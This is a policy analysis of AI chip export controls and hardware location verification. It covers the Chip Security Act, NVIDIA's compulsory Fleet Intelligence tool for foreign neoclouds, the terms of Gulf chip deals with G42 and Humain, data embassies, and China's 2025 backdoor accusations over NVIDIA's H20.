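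Proponents expect the system to be cheap, but their estimates cover different things. The IAPS paper estimates that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. Transformer reports another IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 new landmarks at roughly $25,000 each a year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. The lower figure is probably for a smaller system or one that uses existing servers, as a demonstration with NVIDIA's H100 chips did with Google's cloud. Even $12.5 million would be little compared with the $1 billion of chips that reached China in three months, so cost alone is a weak objection.

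### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and members of both parties sponsored a House version. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the original bill would have required advanced chips to have "chip security mechanisms" before export, starting 180 days after it became law. Exporters would have had to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House also told the government to explore location verification.

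In March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version of the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0. Under the provisions quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman 2026), the Commerce Department would have up to a year to require a mechanism that can reliably verify whether a chip has gone to a prohibited destination, "to the maximum extent practicable". The mechanism could be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure such as periodic audits at the buyer's site.

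A buyer might therefore satisfy the law through audits, if the Commerce Department allowed them, without its chips having to respond to a landmark. Supporters at the CAIS Action Fund, an AI safety advocacy group, point out that this option protects data centres with no internet connection. Rehman objects that owners could hide evidence before a predictable audit, and thinks inspections should be random or at very short notice. She also considers a year too long because AI is developing so fast.

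In July 2026 congressional negotiators moved to attach three export-control measures to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The measures were the Chip Security Act, the AI Overwatch Act, which would block sales of chips as capable as NVIDIA's Blackwell generation to China for at least 18 months, and the MATCH Act, which deals with chipmaking equipment.

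Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, first endorsed the measures on 3 December, the day Huang testified, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Scott's approval was the last the negotiators needed, and they expected to publish the text within days, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026).

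The bill had not yet passed on 7 December, when IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026) quoted Senator Jim Banks, who champions the AI Overwatch Act. Banks said that Cotton and two other senators also had export-control legislation "baked into that bill". This suggests the Chip Security Act is in the package, but the final wording could still change how the checks work. The committee's next hearing, with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, is due on 17 December (Carter (2026), in *Senate banking committee subpoenas Howard Lutnick*). Lutnick's department would have to write the rules.

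### NVIDIA's software becomes compulsory

NVIDIA built its own location verification software while Congress was still debating the bill. Reuters' *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* (2025) described software that could indicate which country a chip is in. Customers could choose to install it, and it used the confidential-computing features of NVIDIA's GPUs. Buyers who wanted these features to protect their data from a cloud operator therefore also got the basis for a location check.

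The same month, NVIDIA announced Fleet Intelligence, a free service that helps customers map their GPUs, monitor their condition and verify their integrity. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) explains that the service uses communication delays and data from the servers to assess whether chips are where they should be. The signed reports work only on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, according to Voltgrid News, although researchers have demonstrated timed checks on the older H100.

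On 30 November 2026 NVIDIA said it would make its Fleet Intelligence tool compulsory for "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out GPUs) outside the United States. Customers use the tool to prove the identity and location of their chips, and the records are used in audits by the US Bureau of Industry and Security (Stanciuc 2026, *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'*). NVIDIA did not give a start date, list the chips covered or explain what would happen to a company that refused.

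Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 GPUs, less than a quarter of the number that smugglers may have moved in two years. Customers choose whether to install it and a smuggler would not, so it probably doesn't cover most of the smuggled chips. To detect smuggling with the tool, NVIDIA would have to notice that a customer was missing. Huang told the Senate that "no company alone can stop smuggling".

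The rule could have more effect on honest foreign buyers. A ministry that runs its own verifier for privacy would lose some of that privacy if it rented from a neocloud that must report to Fleet Intelligence. The ministry's data would stay encrypted, but an American regulator could learn the location of the machines processing it. Mistral's computing service seems to fit NVIDIA's description of a neocloud.

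### What Foster says NVIDIA told him

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents NVIDIA, publicly called the Chip Security Act's tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a former particle physicist and cosponsor of the bill, says NVIDIA's representatives told him something different in private.

According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Foster told MIT Technology Review in November 2026 that he had discussed the technical details with NVIDIA and that its reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this". NVIDIA never put this in writing and did not respond when the magazine asked for confirmation.

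Foster's account is credible because Fleet Intelligence already assesses chip locations, though it is one politician's recollection and he wants the bill to pass. James Petrie, a former Intel firmware engineer interviewed in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, also thinks a firmware update would not take NVIDIA much work. The association may still be right that nobody has tested the checks at scale against smugglers with a government's resources. Foster could be addressing whether NVIDIA can build the system, while the association could be addressing whether it would catch determined smugglers.

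### Reporting, licensing and switching off

Critics often use the term "kill switch" for three different proposals. A chip that reports its location keeps working wherever it is, while a chip with a start-up licence won't start without valid permission. Remote disabling lets someone stop a running chip by sending it a command.

| Measure | Reports location | Needs a licence to start | Allows remote disabling |
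|---|---|---|---|
| Chip Security Act, March 2026 version | Required in some form, though audits could replace electronic checks | Not required | Not required |
| AI Overwatch Act | Apparently not; it restricts sales | Apparently not | Apparently not |
| MATCH Act | Apparently not; it concerns chipmaking equipment | Apparently not | Apparently not |
| Foster's planned bill | Yes, in his 2025 plan | Yes | Not described, but an expired licence could have a similar effect |
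| NVIDIA's rule for neoclouds | Yes | No | No |

CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* argues that the act "explicitly forbids" kill switches, but the clause it quotes only bars anyone from reading the act as requiring mechanisms that "may hinder the capability or functionality" of a chip, such as a kill switch or geofencing, which stops a chip from working outside a permitted area. The Commerce Department therefore could not use the act to demand a kill switch. The clause would not give foreign buyers a ban, because a chipmaker could still add a kill switch voluntarily, and the department might still be able to seek one under another power, for example as a condition of an export licence.

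Foster has supported requiring chips to have a licence to boot since at least 2025. Reuters reported that year that he wanted regulators to write rules for tracking chips and preventing unlicensed ones from booting. In his talk *Regulation of Frontier Models, Confidential Computing & AI Alignment* (Foster, 2025), he proposed licences with a time limit. He now plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU. The system would verify the licence before the chip could connect.

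Time-limited licences would give the US government much more power over foreign buyers than it has through attestation today. A ministry that runs its own verifier can accept expired collateral, but it could not override a chip that would not start without a current licence. The US government could shut down a foreign data centre by not renewing its licences, perhaps the next time the chips restarted. Foreign governments have reason to take this possibility seriously after the June order that cut off Anthropic's models.

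Foster's plan is not part of the Chip Security Act, so it is a poor argument against the act as written. But the act would help build what a licensing system needs, including reliable chip identities and a process for finding chips that don't respond. A foreign buyer might reasonably accept location checks and still ask for a written promise that a chip will never have to pass them in order to start.

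### Would location checks drive customers away?

The chip industry argues that buyers will distrust American chips if the US government requires tracking. In August 2025 NVIDIA wrote that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", because hackers could exploit them (Export Compliance Daily (2025)). Transformer interprets NVIDIA's opposition to tracking as a fear of losing overseas customers' trust and sales. Industry associations had told Congress in July 2025 that the requirements were burdensome and might not achieve their goals.

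The administration wants the world to build its AI on American technology, a goal Huang repeated in his Senate testimony. Some critics fear that tracking would defeat this larger aim. If it makes foreign governments suspicious, some may turn to Chinese suppliers such as Huawei, even though their chips are less capable, which would leave Washington with fewer chips to track.

Supporters reply that a timed check gives nobody access to the data on a chip and reveals only its approximate location. The CAIS Action Fund stresses that companies, not the government, would prove where their chips are. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026), published by the conservative Heritage Foundation, presents the act as a practical way to find out where exported chips go. The IAPS paper adds that better evidence about individual chips could reduce the need for countrywide export restrictions.

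Supporters of the Chip Security Act are right on the technical point that a signed reply to a random number is not a back door. It exposes owners to far less risk than the power chipmakers already have to sign firmware. But if NVIDIA makes the software a condition of business, the owner controls only the installation and can't refuse it without risking its supply of chips. The records may also end up with an American regulator.

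There is less evidence so far that attestation will lead to freer exports. In November 2026 the Commerce Department announced rules that require a licence to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, where it sees a higher risk of diversion (Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). NVIDIA's mandate for neoclouds followed two weeks later, so buyers in those countries face both the checks and the licences. Neither the act, as Rehman quotes it, nor NVIDIA's announcement includes easier approval for buyers who prove where their chips are. Such a provision would make the supporters' case much stronger.

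### What buyers outside the United States have said

Both sides claim to know how foreign customers would react, but no ministry or cloud company outside the United States appears to have published a position on the Chip Security Act or NVIDIA's mandate. The Chinese government has objected to the American measures, but because the United States wants to restrict China's access, those objections are weak evidence of what a German hospital or a Malaysian cloud company thinks.

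The closest evidence comes from an American reseller with customers in Malaysia. Richard Rudometkin, head of global sales at International Computer Concepts, told Martin that honest customers who had already passed background checks now faced "an entirely new layer of compliance". He worried that the export rules could end up "vilifying an entire region". But he would gladly adopt Fleet Intelligence if it helped his customers get approval for their GPUs. He seems more worried about delay than surveillance, though his customers might worry more than he does about sending location records to an American company.

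European trade publications quickly covered the new rule. Le Monde Informatique's *Nvidia impose la traçabilité de ses GPU IA aux néoclouds étrangers* (2026) described NVIDIA as imposing traceability on foreign clouds. In *Nvidia will KI-Cloud-Anbieter außerhalb der USA zur Standortprüfung seiner Chips verpflichten*, Seyfferth (2026) tells German readers what data the service collects and what to clarify if they rent GPUs. These concerns are reasonable, but they come from journalists rather than from customers who have refused to buy.

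The silence is hard to interpret. NVIDIA announced the mandate only at the end of November, and buyers who need licences or a place in the queue for chips have good reason not to criticise it publicly. Some may object in private, and others may consider location reporting a minor condition of getting Blackwell GPUs. The industry's prediction of lost trust is therefore plausible but unproven.

If the EU adopts the Cloud and AI Development Act as proposed, European neoclouds may have to take a position on NVIDIA's rule. The rule would require them to use Fleet Intelligence, a service that collects server data for American export audits. This could conflict with the act's limits on sending customer data abroad if regulators decided that those limits covered the server records. The neoclouds might then need a version of the service that keeps the detailed records in Europe.

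## On what terms do the Gulf states and other importers take American chips?

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia get American AI chips by promising the US government that they will keep the chips, and access to them, away from China. These deals therefore mainly give the US government evidence about the buyer, which accepts monitoring in return for supply. The health ministry, by contrast, wants evidence that someone else's server will protect its records. The published agreements don't address whether the buyer can trust the chipmaker.

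Washington has some reason to worry. Reuters' *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China* reports that Huawei and Alibaba Cloud operate in the UAE, and cites a source who said organised smugglers had moved AI chips to China from countries including Malaysia, Singapore and the UAE.

American AI companies want assurance too, because they plan to run their models in the Gulf, and anyone who copies a model's weights (the numbers set during training) can run the model. OpenAI could use attestation to protect its weights in Abu Dhabi, much as the ministry protects its records. OpenAI would then rely on an American chipmaker's signature, but it has less reason than a foreign ministry to fear that Washington will misuse that signature.

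### From Microsoft's investment to Stargate UAE

In April 2024 Microsoft announced a $1.5 billion partnership with G42, Abu Dhabi's leading AI company. Microsoft (2024) described a binding "Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement", which is between the two companies despite its name, though they drew it up in close consultation with both governments. The agreement sets standards for cybersecurity, export controls, data protection and responsible AI, according to the UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*. According to CEPA, the Biden administration allowed the deal reluctantly and required G42 to cut its ties with Chinese technology firms and engineers. The full agreement does not appear to be public, so outsiders can't tell whether it requires attestation.

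The plans grew much larger in May 2025, when President Trump visited Abu Dhabi and the two countries announced a 5-gigawatt AI campus there. Its centrepiece is Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt computing cluster that G42 is building for OpenAI, with Oracle, Cisco, NVIDIA and the Japanese investor SoftBank as partners. The companies said at the project's announcement that OpenAI and Oracle would operate the cluster.

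The UAE's ambassador in Washington described the security terms in general language. In *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership*, Al Otaiba (2025) promised regular audits, third-party validation and "active oversight by both nations' governments", all meant to prevent diversion of the chips and unauthorised access to them. He did not mention any right for the UAE to inspect the chips' firmware or the maker's handling of its signing keys.

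Stargate UAE's hardware could limit how much protection attestation provides there. NVIDIA is supplying Grace Blackwell systems, according to *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk* (Hancock, 2026). As at HammerHAI and Mistral, these systems may not offer full confidential computing, so OpenAI may have to rely more on physical security and vetted staff.

### 35,000 chips each

G42 also wanted chips of its own. In October 2025 it argued that it could safely "house and own" the most advanced processors, after the Trump administration reportedly left it out of a deal to export NVIDIA chips to a few companies (Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* (2025)).

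G42 got its approval the next month, together with Humain, an AI company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund. The Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* allowed each company to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300 chips, on condition that it met "rigorous security and reporting requirements". *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department* (Pietsch, 2025) reports that BIS would monitor compliance.

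The department's statement did not set out the requirements. Two months later, the Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) still recommended that the government publicise them. The licences may well require location checks or signed usage records, but the public terms do not show whether they do.

| Deal | Who operates the site | Who may use it | Reports to Washington | Published terms on attestation, telemetry or location |
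|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and G42, 2024 | The two companies, for their joint infrastructure | No public list | No public details | None |
| Stargate UAE, 2025 | OpenAI and Oracle, on a site that G42 builds | OpenAI | Audits and oversight by both governments | None |
| G42's licence, 2025 | G42 | No public list | Required, but the details are not public | None |
| Humain's licence, 2025 | Humain | No public list | Required, but the details are not public | None |

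Hours before its licence was approved, Humain said it planned to buy 600,000 NVIDIA chips. The licence covered less than 6% of that number. By October 2026, Humain's firm plans were much smaller. Hancock describes a programme of about 27,000 GPUs and up to 84 megawatts, starting in late 2026, with larger deployments from mid-2027.

Much of that capacity will not serve Saudi users. *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (The National, 2026) reports that 50 of the 84 megawatts are for an unnamed American customer. Humain also needs outside money and is preparing to sell shares to the public (Hancock, *Saudi AI giant races to fund data center expansion*, 2026). In this part of its business, Humain is more like a landlord for American companies than a government seeking control of its own AI, which helps explain why the US government's assurance gets much more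 attention than the buyer's.

### How G42 offers to be watched

G42 keeps controlled American chips in what it calls its Regulated Technology Environment, a set of rules and technical barriers around its data centres that it developed under the guidance of the American and Emirati governments. The controls G42 lists are staff screening, strict authorisation, continuous logging, and separation of the controlled machines from others. They follow principles from NIST SP 800-53, the American government's catalogue of security measures for its own computer systems.

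In February 2026 G42 announced that it intended to go further and build a "Common Operating Picture", a monitoring system for its American chips. The system would:

- verify where the chips are and who physically controls them
- show continuously how G42 has deployed them and for what use
- track computing down to individual tokens, the words or pieces of words that a language model processes
- give regulators a channel for raising questions

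This is more intrusive than a timed location check, which doesn't show who is using a chip. Jacob Helberg, the State Department's under secretary for economic affairs, told a House committee that American policymakers could get "total transparency" about improper access to G42's clusters. He stressed that the scheme was voluntary and called it a possible model for other companies (Combs (2026), in *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work*).

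It is unclear how much of the system works. After a meeting in March, the State Department described the Regulated Technology Environment as operational, but said that G42 and its American partners were still "exploring" the monitoring system (Bloomberg's *US, UAE to 'Deepen' AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026)). The UAE Embassy now describes a pilot that offers real-time visibility and tracks every token and workload. This probably reflects the design better than everyday practice, since a pilot might not cover all of G42's machines.

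G42 promises "cryptographic" tracking in its announcement but does not mention attestation. Encryption alone would not make a usage record trustworthy, because G42 could encrypt a false one. A better system would count tokens with a program inside a protected virtual machine and attest that program. This would work like the health ministry's check, except that the US government would decide whether to accept the attestation report.

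How the program affects customers depends on what it records. Suppose a hospital sends a 600-token question to a model on G42's cluster and gets a 400-token answer. A simple meter could record the hospital's name, the time and a total of 1,000 tokens without keeping any of the text. But that record wouldn't show whether the hospital was summarising patient notes or helping a sanctioned company design missiles. To check that, someone would have to inspect the text or limit which programs can run. G42 promises to verify "authorized application" of AI workloads but doesn't explain how, so a cautious customer should ask before sending confidential data.

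### Chips without a licence

On 10 July 2026 the United States stopped requiring licences for many of the UAE's chip purchases. The rule, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026), moved the country into Country Group A:5, which includes most of America's close allies, but BIS still requires a licence for chips unless the recipient is on an approved list.

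The list covers UAE government agencies, including the armed forces, and eight American companies with their subsidiaries: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. It also covers G42 and its cloud company Core42. Other state-owned companies and government contractors can apply to be added, and the Commerce Secretary has 30 days to decide.

The rule does not require attestation, telemetry or location checks. *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2026) argues that the rule removed safeguards. Companies such as G42 can now buy chips without the security conditions in earlier licences, which also limited China's remote access to data centres in the UAE. But Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, called some of the commentary inaccurate and said the decision would strengthen AI security (Combs, 2026, *US decision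 to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*).

Al Kaissi could be right about what G42 does, because the company can keep its controls even if no licence requires them. But Leber and his colleagues have the better argument about what Washington can enforce. Without licence conditions, BIS can't respond to weaker monitoring at G42 by revoking a licence, though it keeps some power under separate rules on dangerous end uses and end users, which still apply to everyone on the list.

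BIS's approval of G42 and Core42 also expires automatically on 6 April 2027 unless the agency gives notice otherwise. In the rule, BIS says it expects the two companies to "become U.S. companies" by then or apply again. Emirati officials have reportedly promised that American investors will own most of G42. Leber and colleagues acknowledge that this would give Washington more oversight, but think the United States otherwise got little in return.

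This seems to understate the concession. If G42 became an American company, US authorities could much more easily use the CLOUD Act to demand data it stores in Abu Dhabi, and its services would fall under Section 702 of FISA if Congress restored that law. The UAE would have secured chips for its national AI company partly by giving up the company's nationality. A health ministry that wanted protection from American legal orders would consider that a very large concession.

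The UAE is also the best available test of whether monitoring gets a buyer freer access. G42 offered to track its chips in February and was exempted from licensing in July. This fits the argument that better evidence about chips allows looser controls, but BIS does not mention the monitoring system in the rule. It justifies the change with the UAE's military cooperation, its support against Iran, more than $1 trillion of investment in the United States, and its own export controls. The monitoring may have reassured officials, but a country without the UAE's money and military value could not count on the same result.

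Saudi Arabia did not get the same treatment, but Leber and his colleagues expect it to ask for it. The UAE's new freedom could shrink. Core42 rents out computing, so it may have to use NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence tool, which is compulsory for foreign neoclouds, and the Chip Security Act could add a legal requirement. Winter-Levy told Hancock that he expected NVIDIA to honour its Gulf contracts but focus more on compliance and checks on end use.

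### Data embassies

The Gulf states also want to host other governments' data, and those governments share European buyers' worry about foreign control. One proposed solution is a data embassy, which is all or part of a data centre where the host country agrees to let the guest country's law govern the data. Estonia set up the first in Luxembourg, under a 2017 agreement, to protect copies of essential state records from an attack on Estonia.

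Saudi Arabia published a draft Global AI Hub Law in April 2025 that would adapt the idea for commercial AI. The draft describes three kinds of hub:

- A private hub, which a foreign government uses exclusively under an agreement with Saudi Arabia, with privileges similar to an embassy's.
- An extended hub, where an approved operator serves customers under the foreign country's law.
- A virtual hub, where a Saudi provider hosts customer data under the law of a designated foreign country, and Saudi courts help to enforce that country's orders.

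G42 launched its own version, Digital Embassies, in January 2026, with an operating model called Greenshield. G42 (2026) says this lets governments keep full legal authority over data and systems wherever the machines are. The company is selling the service, so its claim of "full" authority deserves some caution.

A treaty can stop a local court from ordering an operator to hand over a guest's records. It also gives the guest grounds for complaint if the host breaks its promise, but it can't stop an administrator from reading the server's memory. To prevent that, the guest needs confidential computing and control of its own encryption keys, and it would still face the physical attacks that ANSSI describes.

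A data embassy protects a country against the host government much better than against the chipmaker's government. Suppose a small country stores its tax records in a data embassy in Abu Dhabi. Its own law governs the records, and the UAE has promised not to interfere. The United States is not a party to that agreement and could still restrict exports of firmware and attestation collateral to the site. If the operator becomes an American company, the United States could try to compel it directly. American officials might also learn from the operator's monitoring system when the tax authority uses its machines.

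The monitoring and the embassy could coexist if the guest held the keys, its workloads ran inside protected virtual machines, and the meter reported only totals. A guest would want the right to inspect and rebuild the metering program so that the guest could check the program's measurement in the attestation report. Neither the Saudi draft nor G42's announcement appears to offer that right.

### What the Gulf buyers keep

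G42 and Humain can own their chips, which is better than renting them from an American company operating in their countries. An owner chooses its customers and can keep using the machines if a cloud company leaves. But owning the chips doesn't let G42 sign their firmware, and a Gulf owner has the same problem as a European one if the chipmaker stops supplying attestation collateral.

The published terms neither prevent buyers or their customers from holding encryption keys locally nor guarantee that they can, and the unpublished licences of 2025 could contain limits. Local keys would be compatible with Washington's main aim, since an inspector can confirm that a chip is in Abu Dhabi without being able to decrypt the data on it. They are harder to reconcile with a demand to know what every customer is doing.

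The buyers also use several suppliers. Humain is expanding its capacity with AMD and Cisco as well as NVIDIA, and Amazon is preparing a cloud region in Saudi Arabia (Combs (2026), in *Saudi Arabia expands AI capacity with AMD and Cisco*). G42 works with AMD, Qualcomm and Cerebras, which makes very large AI chips. This protects the buyers if NVIDIA runs short or raises its prices, but gives them almost no protection from US export controls, because all of these companies are American.

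The UAE officially says it is not looking for an alternative. "We are not hedging," Ambassador Al Otaiba said in a statement on the UAE Embassy's website. At the March meeting with American officials, the Emirati side wanted closer alignment with US technology and standards while keeping control of its sovereign decisions (The National's *US-UAE AI working group's first meeting 'deepens alignment'* (2026)).

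Gulf investors have been a little less exclusive. Leber and his colleagues note that MGX, an Abu Dhabi fund, put more money into a Paris data centre built around Mistral, and that the Saudi oil company Aramco invested in the French quantum-computing firm Pasqal. They read these investments as a sign of interest in keeping options outside the American and Chinese systems. However, the Mistral investment diversifies models and ownership more than chips, because Mistral's own computing service uses NVIDIA hardware.

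### The American package for everyone else

The US government wants to sell complete AI systems to more countries. In July 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to create the American AI Exports Program. Groups of companies propose packages that include chips and servers, data systems, models, security measures and applications, and name the countries they want to sell to. The government can support the packages it selects with loans, guarantees and diplomacy.

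CSET's *U.S. AI Statecraft* links the order to earlier policies, including the Microsoft and G42 deal and a scheme that lets preapproved data-centre operators import chips if they follow strict compliance rules. The Gulf deals have thus been partly a trial for a wider export policy.

The order requires security measures for the models in a package, but it sets no rule on attestation or on who holds a chip's root key. A buyer that took the whole package could depend on American companies for the processor, the cloud software and the model. The buyer could reduce this dependence by asking for an open-weight model and running its own verifier, though the order gives it no right to either.

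### Malaysia, India, South Korea and Japan

American controls have been much lighter for most other importers. BIS has been enforcing its worldwide licence requirement for the most advanced chips only in certain groups of countries, and it exempts those in group A:5, such as Japan, South Korea and India. But a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China needs a licence even if it receives the chips in Malaysia or Singapore, according to Mondaq, a legal news service.

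None of the four countries here appears to have a published rule on who may hold the root key of a chip in a sovereign-AI system. Their programmes mostly focus on GPU numbers, subsidised access and support for local models. The countries may have judged the risk small, discussed it in secret, or bought the only chips available in sufficient numbers, so the lack of a published rule is not evidence that their security agencies have examined and approved the American root.

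Malaysia shows that an importer can accept more policing without getting easier access. In July 2025 it began requiring anyone who exports American high-performance AI chips or moves them through the country to get a permit and give at least 30 days' notice. Like Washington's rule, this one concerns diversion rather than whether the buyer trusts the chip. The United States nevertheless announced licence requirements for exports to Malaysia in November 2026. The UAE had moved in the opposite direction four months earlier.

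Malaysian companies use NVIDIA chips for local AI services. A deputy minister announced a system based on Huawei's Ascend chips in May 2025, but her office withdrew the statement within about a day. The government also agreed to pay the British company Arm $250 million over ten years for chip designs and training. Malaysian companies could use these to design processors with their own roots of trust, but the agreement does not supply a replacement for an NVIDIA GPU.

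India buys from a wider range of suppliers. Its government approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024 with a five-year budget of about 104 billion rupees, roughly $1.25 billion. The mission subsidizes computing that researchers and start-ups rent from private companies. By late 2025 those companies had offered more than 38,000 AI processors, mostly from NVIDIA but also from AMD, Intel, Amazon and Google. A start-up can choose among several roots of trust, but an American company holds each of them. India also funds processor designs at public institutions, including the SHAKTI and VEGA families. These processors use RISC-V, an open standard that any company can build on, but they are far too small to train a large model.

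South Korea has made the largest announced purchase of the four. In October 2025 NVIDIA said it would supply the country with more than 260,000 GPUs. The government would get up to 50,000 for national projects, Samsung, SK and Hyundai up to 50,000 each, and the internet company Naver 60,000. The government also funds Korean language models, so a ministry could run a Korean model in a Korean-owned data centre and still depend on NVIDIA's signature.

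Korea's alternatives are more practical than Malaysia's or India's because its start-ups already sell AI chips. Rebellions and FuriosaAI design accelerators for running trained models, and the electronics group LG chose FuriosaAI's for its own model in 2025. Such a chip could replace an American GPU for a ministry that only needs to run a model. The ministry would also need a protected main processor and attestation it could check, and switching accelerators provides neither.

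Japan is doing the most to develop a domestic main processor. It has subsidised domestic cloud companies that buy NVIDIA GPUs, including up to ¥50 billion for Sakura Internet, but it also supports Fujitsu's development of a server processor called MONAKA. Fujitsu plans to release MONAKA in 2027 with Arm's technology for protecting whole virtual machines, which SiPearl's Rhea1 lacks. If Fujitsu also creates and guards the signing keys, a Japanese ministry could verify a confidential virtual machine using a Japanese root of trust.

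The ministry would still need hardware to run large models. For FugakuNEXT, the successor to Japan's best-known supercomputer, the research institute RIKEN plans to combine a later Fujitsu processor with NVIDIA GPUs around 2030. An attested workload on such a machine would have a Japanese and an American root of trust, and the model's weights and the user's prompts would pass through the GPUs, whose attestation depends on NVIDIA's signature.

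## What did China object to, and what did it still buy?

China has objected more loudly to American chips than any other importer, yet its companies are trying to buy millions of them. On 31 July 2025 its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), summoned NVIDIA to explain suspected backdoors in the H20, a chip NVIDIA had designed for the Chinese market to comply with American export controls. The US government had banned sales of the H20 in April and allowed them again in July, and NVIDIA had just ordered 300,000 from its manufacturer, TSMC, according to DW's *网信办约谈后 英伟达：芯片没有“后门”漏洞*.

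### The summons and NVIDIA's reply

Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) translates the regulator's notice. The notice cited American lawmakers who wanted exported chips to have tracking features, and unnamed American AI experts who had discussed tracking and remote shutdown. Lawmakers had indeed proposed such tracking in the Chip Security Act, which was already before Congress, and the White House had endorsed work on location verification the week before the summons. Trivium China's *CAC targets Nvidia's H20 chip over "backdoor" concerns* (2025) also points to Representative Foster's tracking plan. Under that plan, chips would need a licence to start up, which may have given the regulator the idea of remote shutdown.

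The CAC's summons asked NVIDIA for an explanation and supporting documents, which is not a penalty under Chinese law. Geopolitechs puts the likely maximum fine for a company at only 500,000 yuan (roughly $70,000). A formal cybersecurity review was a greater risk to NVIDIA. The CAC opened one into the American memory-chip maker Micron in March 2023. Micron failed it seven weeks later, and some operators of critical infrastructure then had to remove its products. The CAC does not appear to have opened such a review of the H20.

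NVIDIA denied the same day that its chips had backdoors or gave anyone remote access or control. It gave its reasons on 5 August in a blog post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. NVIDIA argues there that an off switch built into every chip would be a single point of failure, which hackers could use against hospital scanners or air-traffic radar. Its main example is the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip that the US National Security Agency promoted in 1993. The design was meant to give the government access to spare keys, but researchers found serious flaws in it. NVIDIA also rejects the comparison with "find my phone", because that is optional software the owner controls. It likens a built-in switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake.

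This is a good argument against hardwired switches, but it doesn't cover a shutdown function that NVIDIA could add in a signed firmware update. The post also defends monitoring software by saying that customers know about it and consent to it. That defence became weaker in November 2026, when NVIDIA said it would make its location software compulsory for foreign neoclouds. None of this shows that the 2025 denial was false.

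### What evidence did China offer?

The CAC published no test results, code or example of a chip that someone had tracked or switched off. Its claim about the experts is also ambiguous in English. In Geopolitechs' translation, they revealed that NVIDIA's tracking and shutdown technologies were "already mature", which may mean just that NVIDIA could build them. In the news report quoted by the security technologist Bruce Schneier, they revealed that the chips "have location tracking" (Schneier (2025), in *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*). NVIDIA's later software suggests that the first version was largely right about tracking, but the software is not evidence of a hidden function in the H20.

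In *How the United States Installs 'Backdoors' in Chips* (2025), Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, also used the Clipper Chip, this time as an example of American backdoors. The account asserted that a hardware backdoor could allow remote shutdown, according to SemiWiki's *Chinese state media says Nvidia H20 chips not safe for China*. The Clipper Chip does show that an American agency once wanted backdoor access, but Washington promoted the chip openly, and it isn't evidence of what is inside an H20.

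Outside observers were mostly doubtful. Paul Triolo, a China technology expert at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, said he was "skeptical" and cited the lack of detail. Readers of Schneier's blog pointed out that a GPU relies on its host computer for its network connection, so a shutdown command would have to get through that computer and the data centre's defences. Blog comments carry little authority, but this reasoning is sound for a data centre that blocks outside connections.

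The readers also discussed an exception, a chip that would stop working unless it regularly received permission to continue. Isolating such a chip would trigger the shutdown instead of preventing it. The owner would soon notice, unless the designers had built in a delay of several years.

No independent laboratory appears to have published an examination of the H20 that could settle the matter. Gu and colleagues tested an H100, a chip from the same generation, for leaks in confidential computing, not for hidden switches. The accusation is therefore unproven, but outsiders can't rule it out.

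The *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, demanded "convincing security proofs" from NVIDIA. Attestation could not provide them, because a signed report would show only that the chip was running firmware NVIDIA had approved, and NVIDIA was the company under suspicion. An audit like the one Britain conducted of Huawei would have been more useful, though neither side seems to have proposed one publicly.

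### From the H20 to the H200

Chinese authorities told companies to avoid the H20 in the weeks around the summons. They were firmest about its use in government and national-security work, by state enterprises and private companies alike (Bloomberg Government, *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot*, 2025).

The next dispute was over the H200, which is roughly six times as powerful as the H20. The United States formally cleared it for sale to China in January 2026, but Chinese customs told shipping agents that the chip could not enter the country. Later that month, while Jensen Huang was visiting China, Beijing let ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent buy more than 400,000. Chinese companies had ordered over two million (TRT World's *China approves first Nvidia H200 chip imports as Beijing recalibrates AI policy* (2026)).

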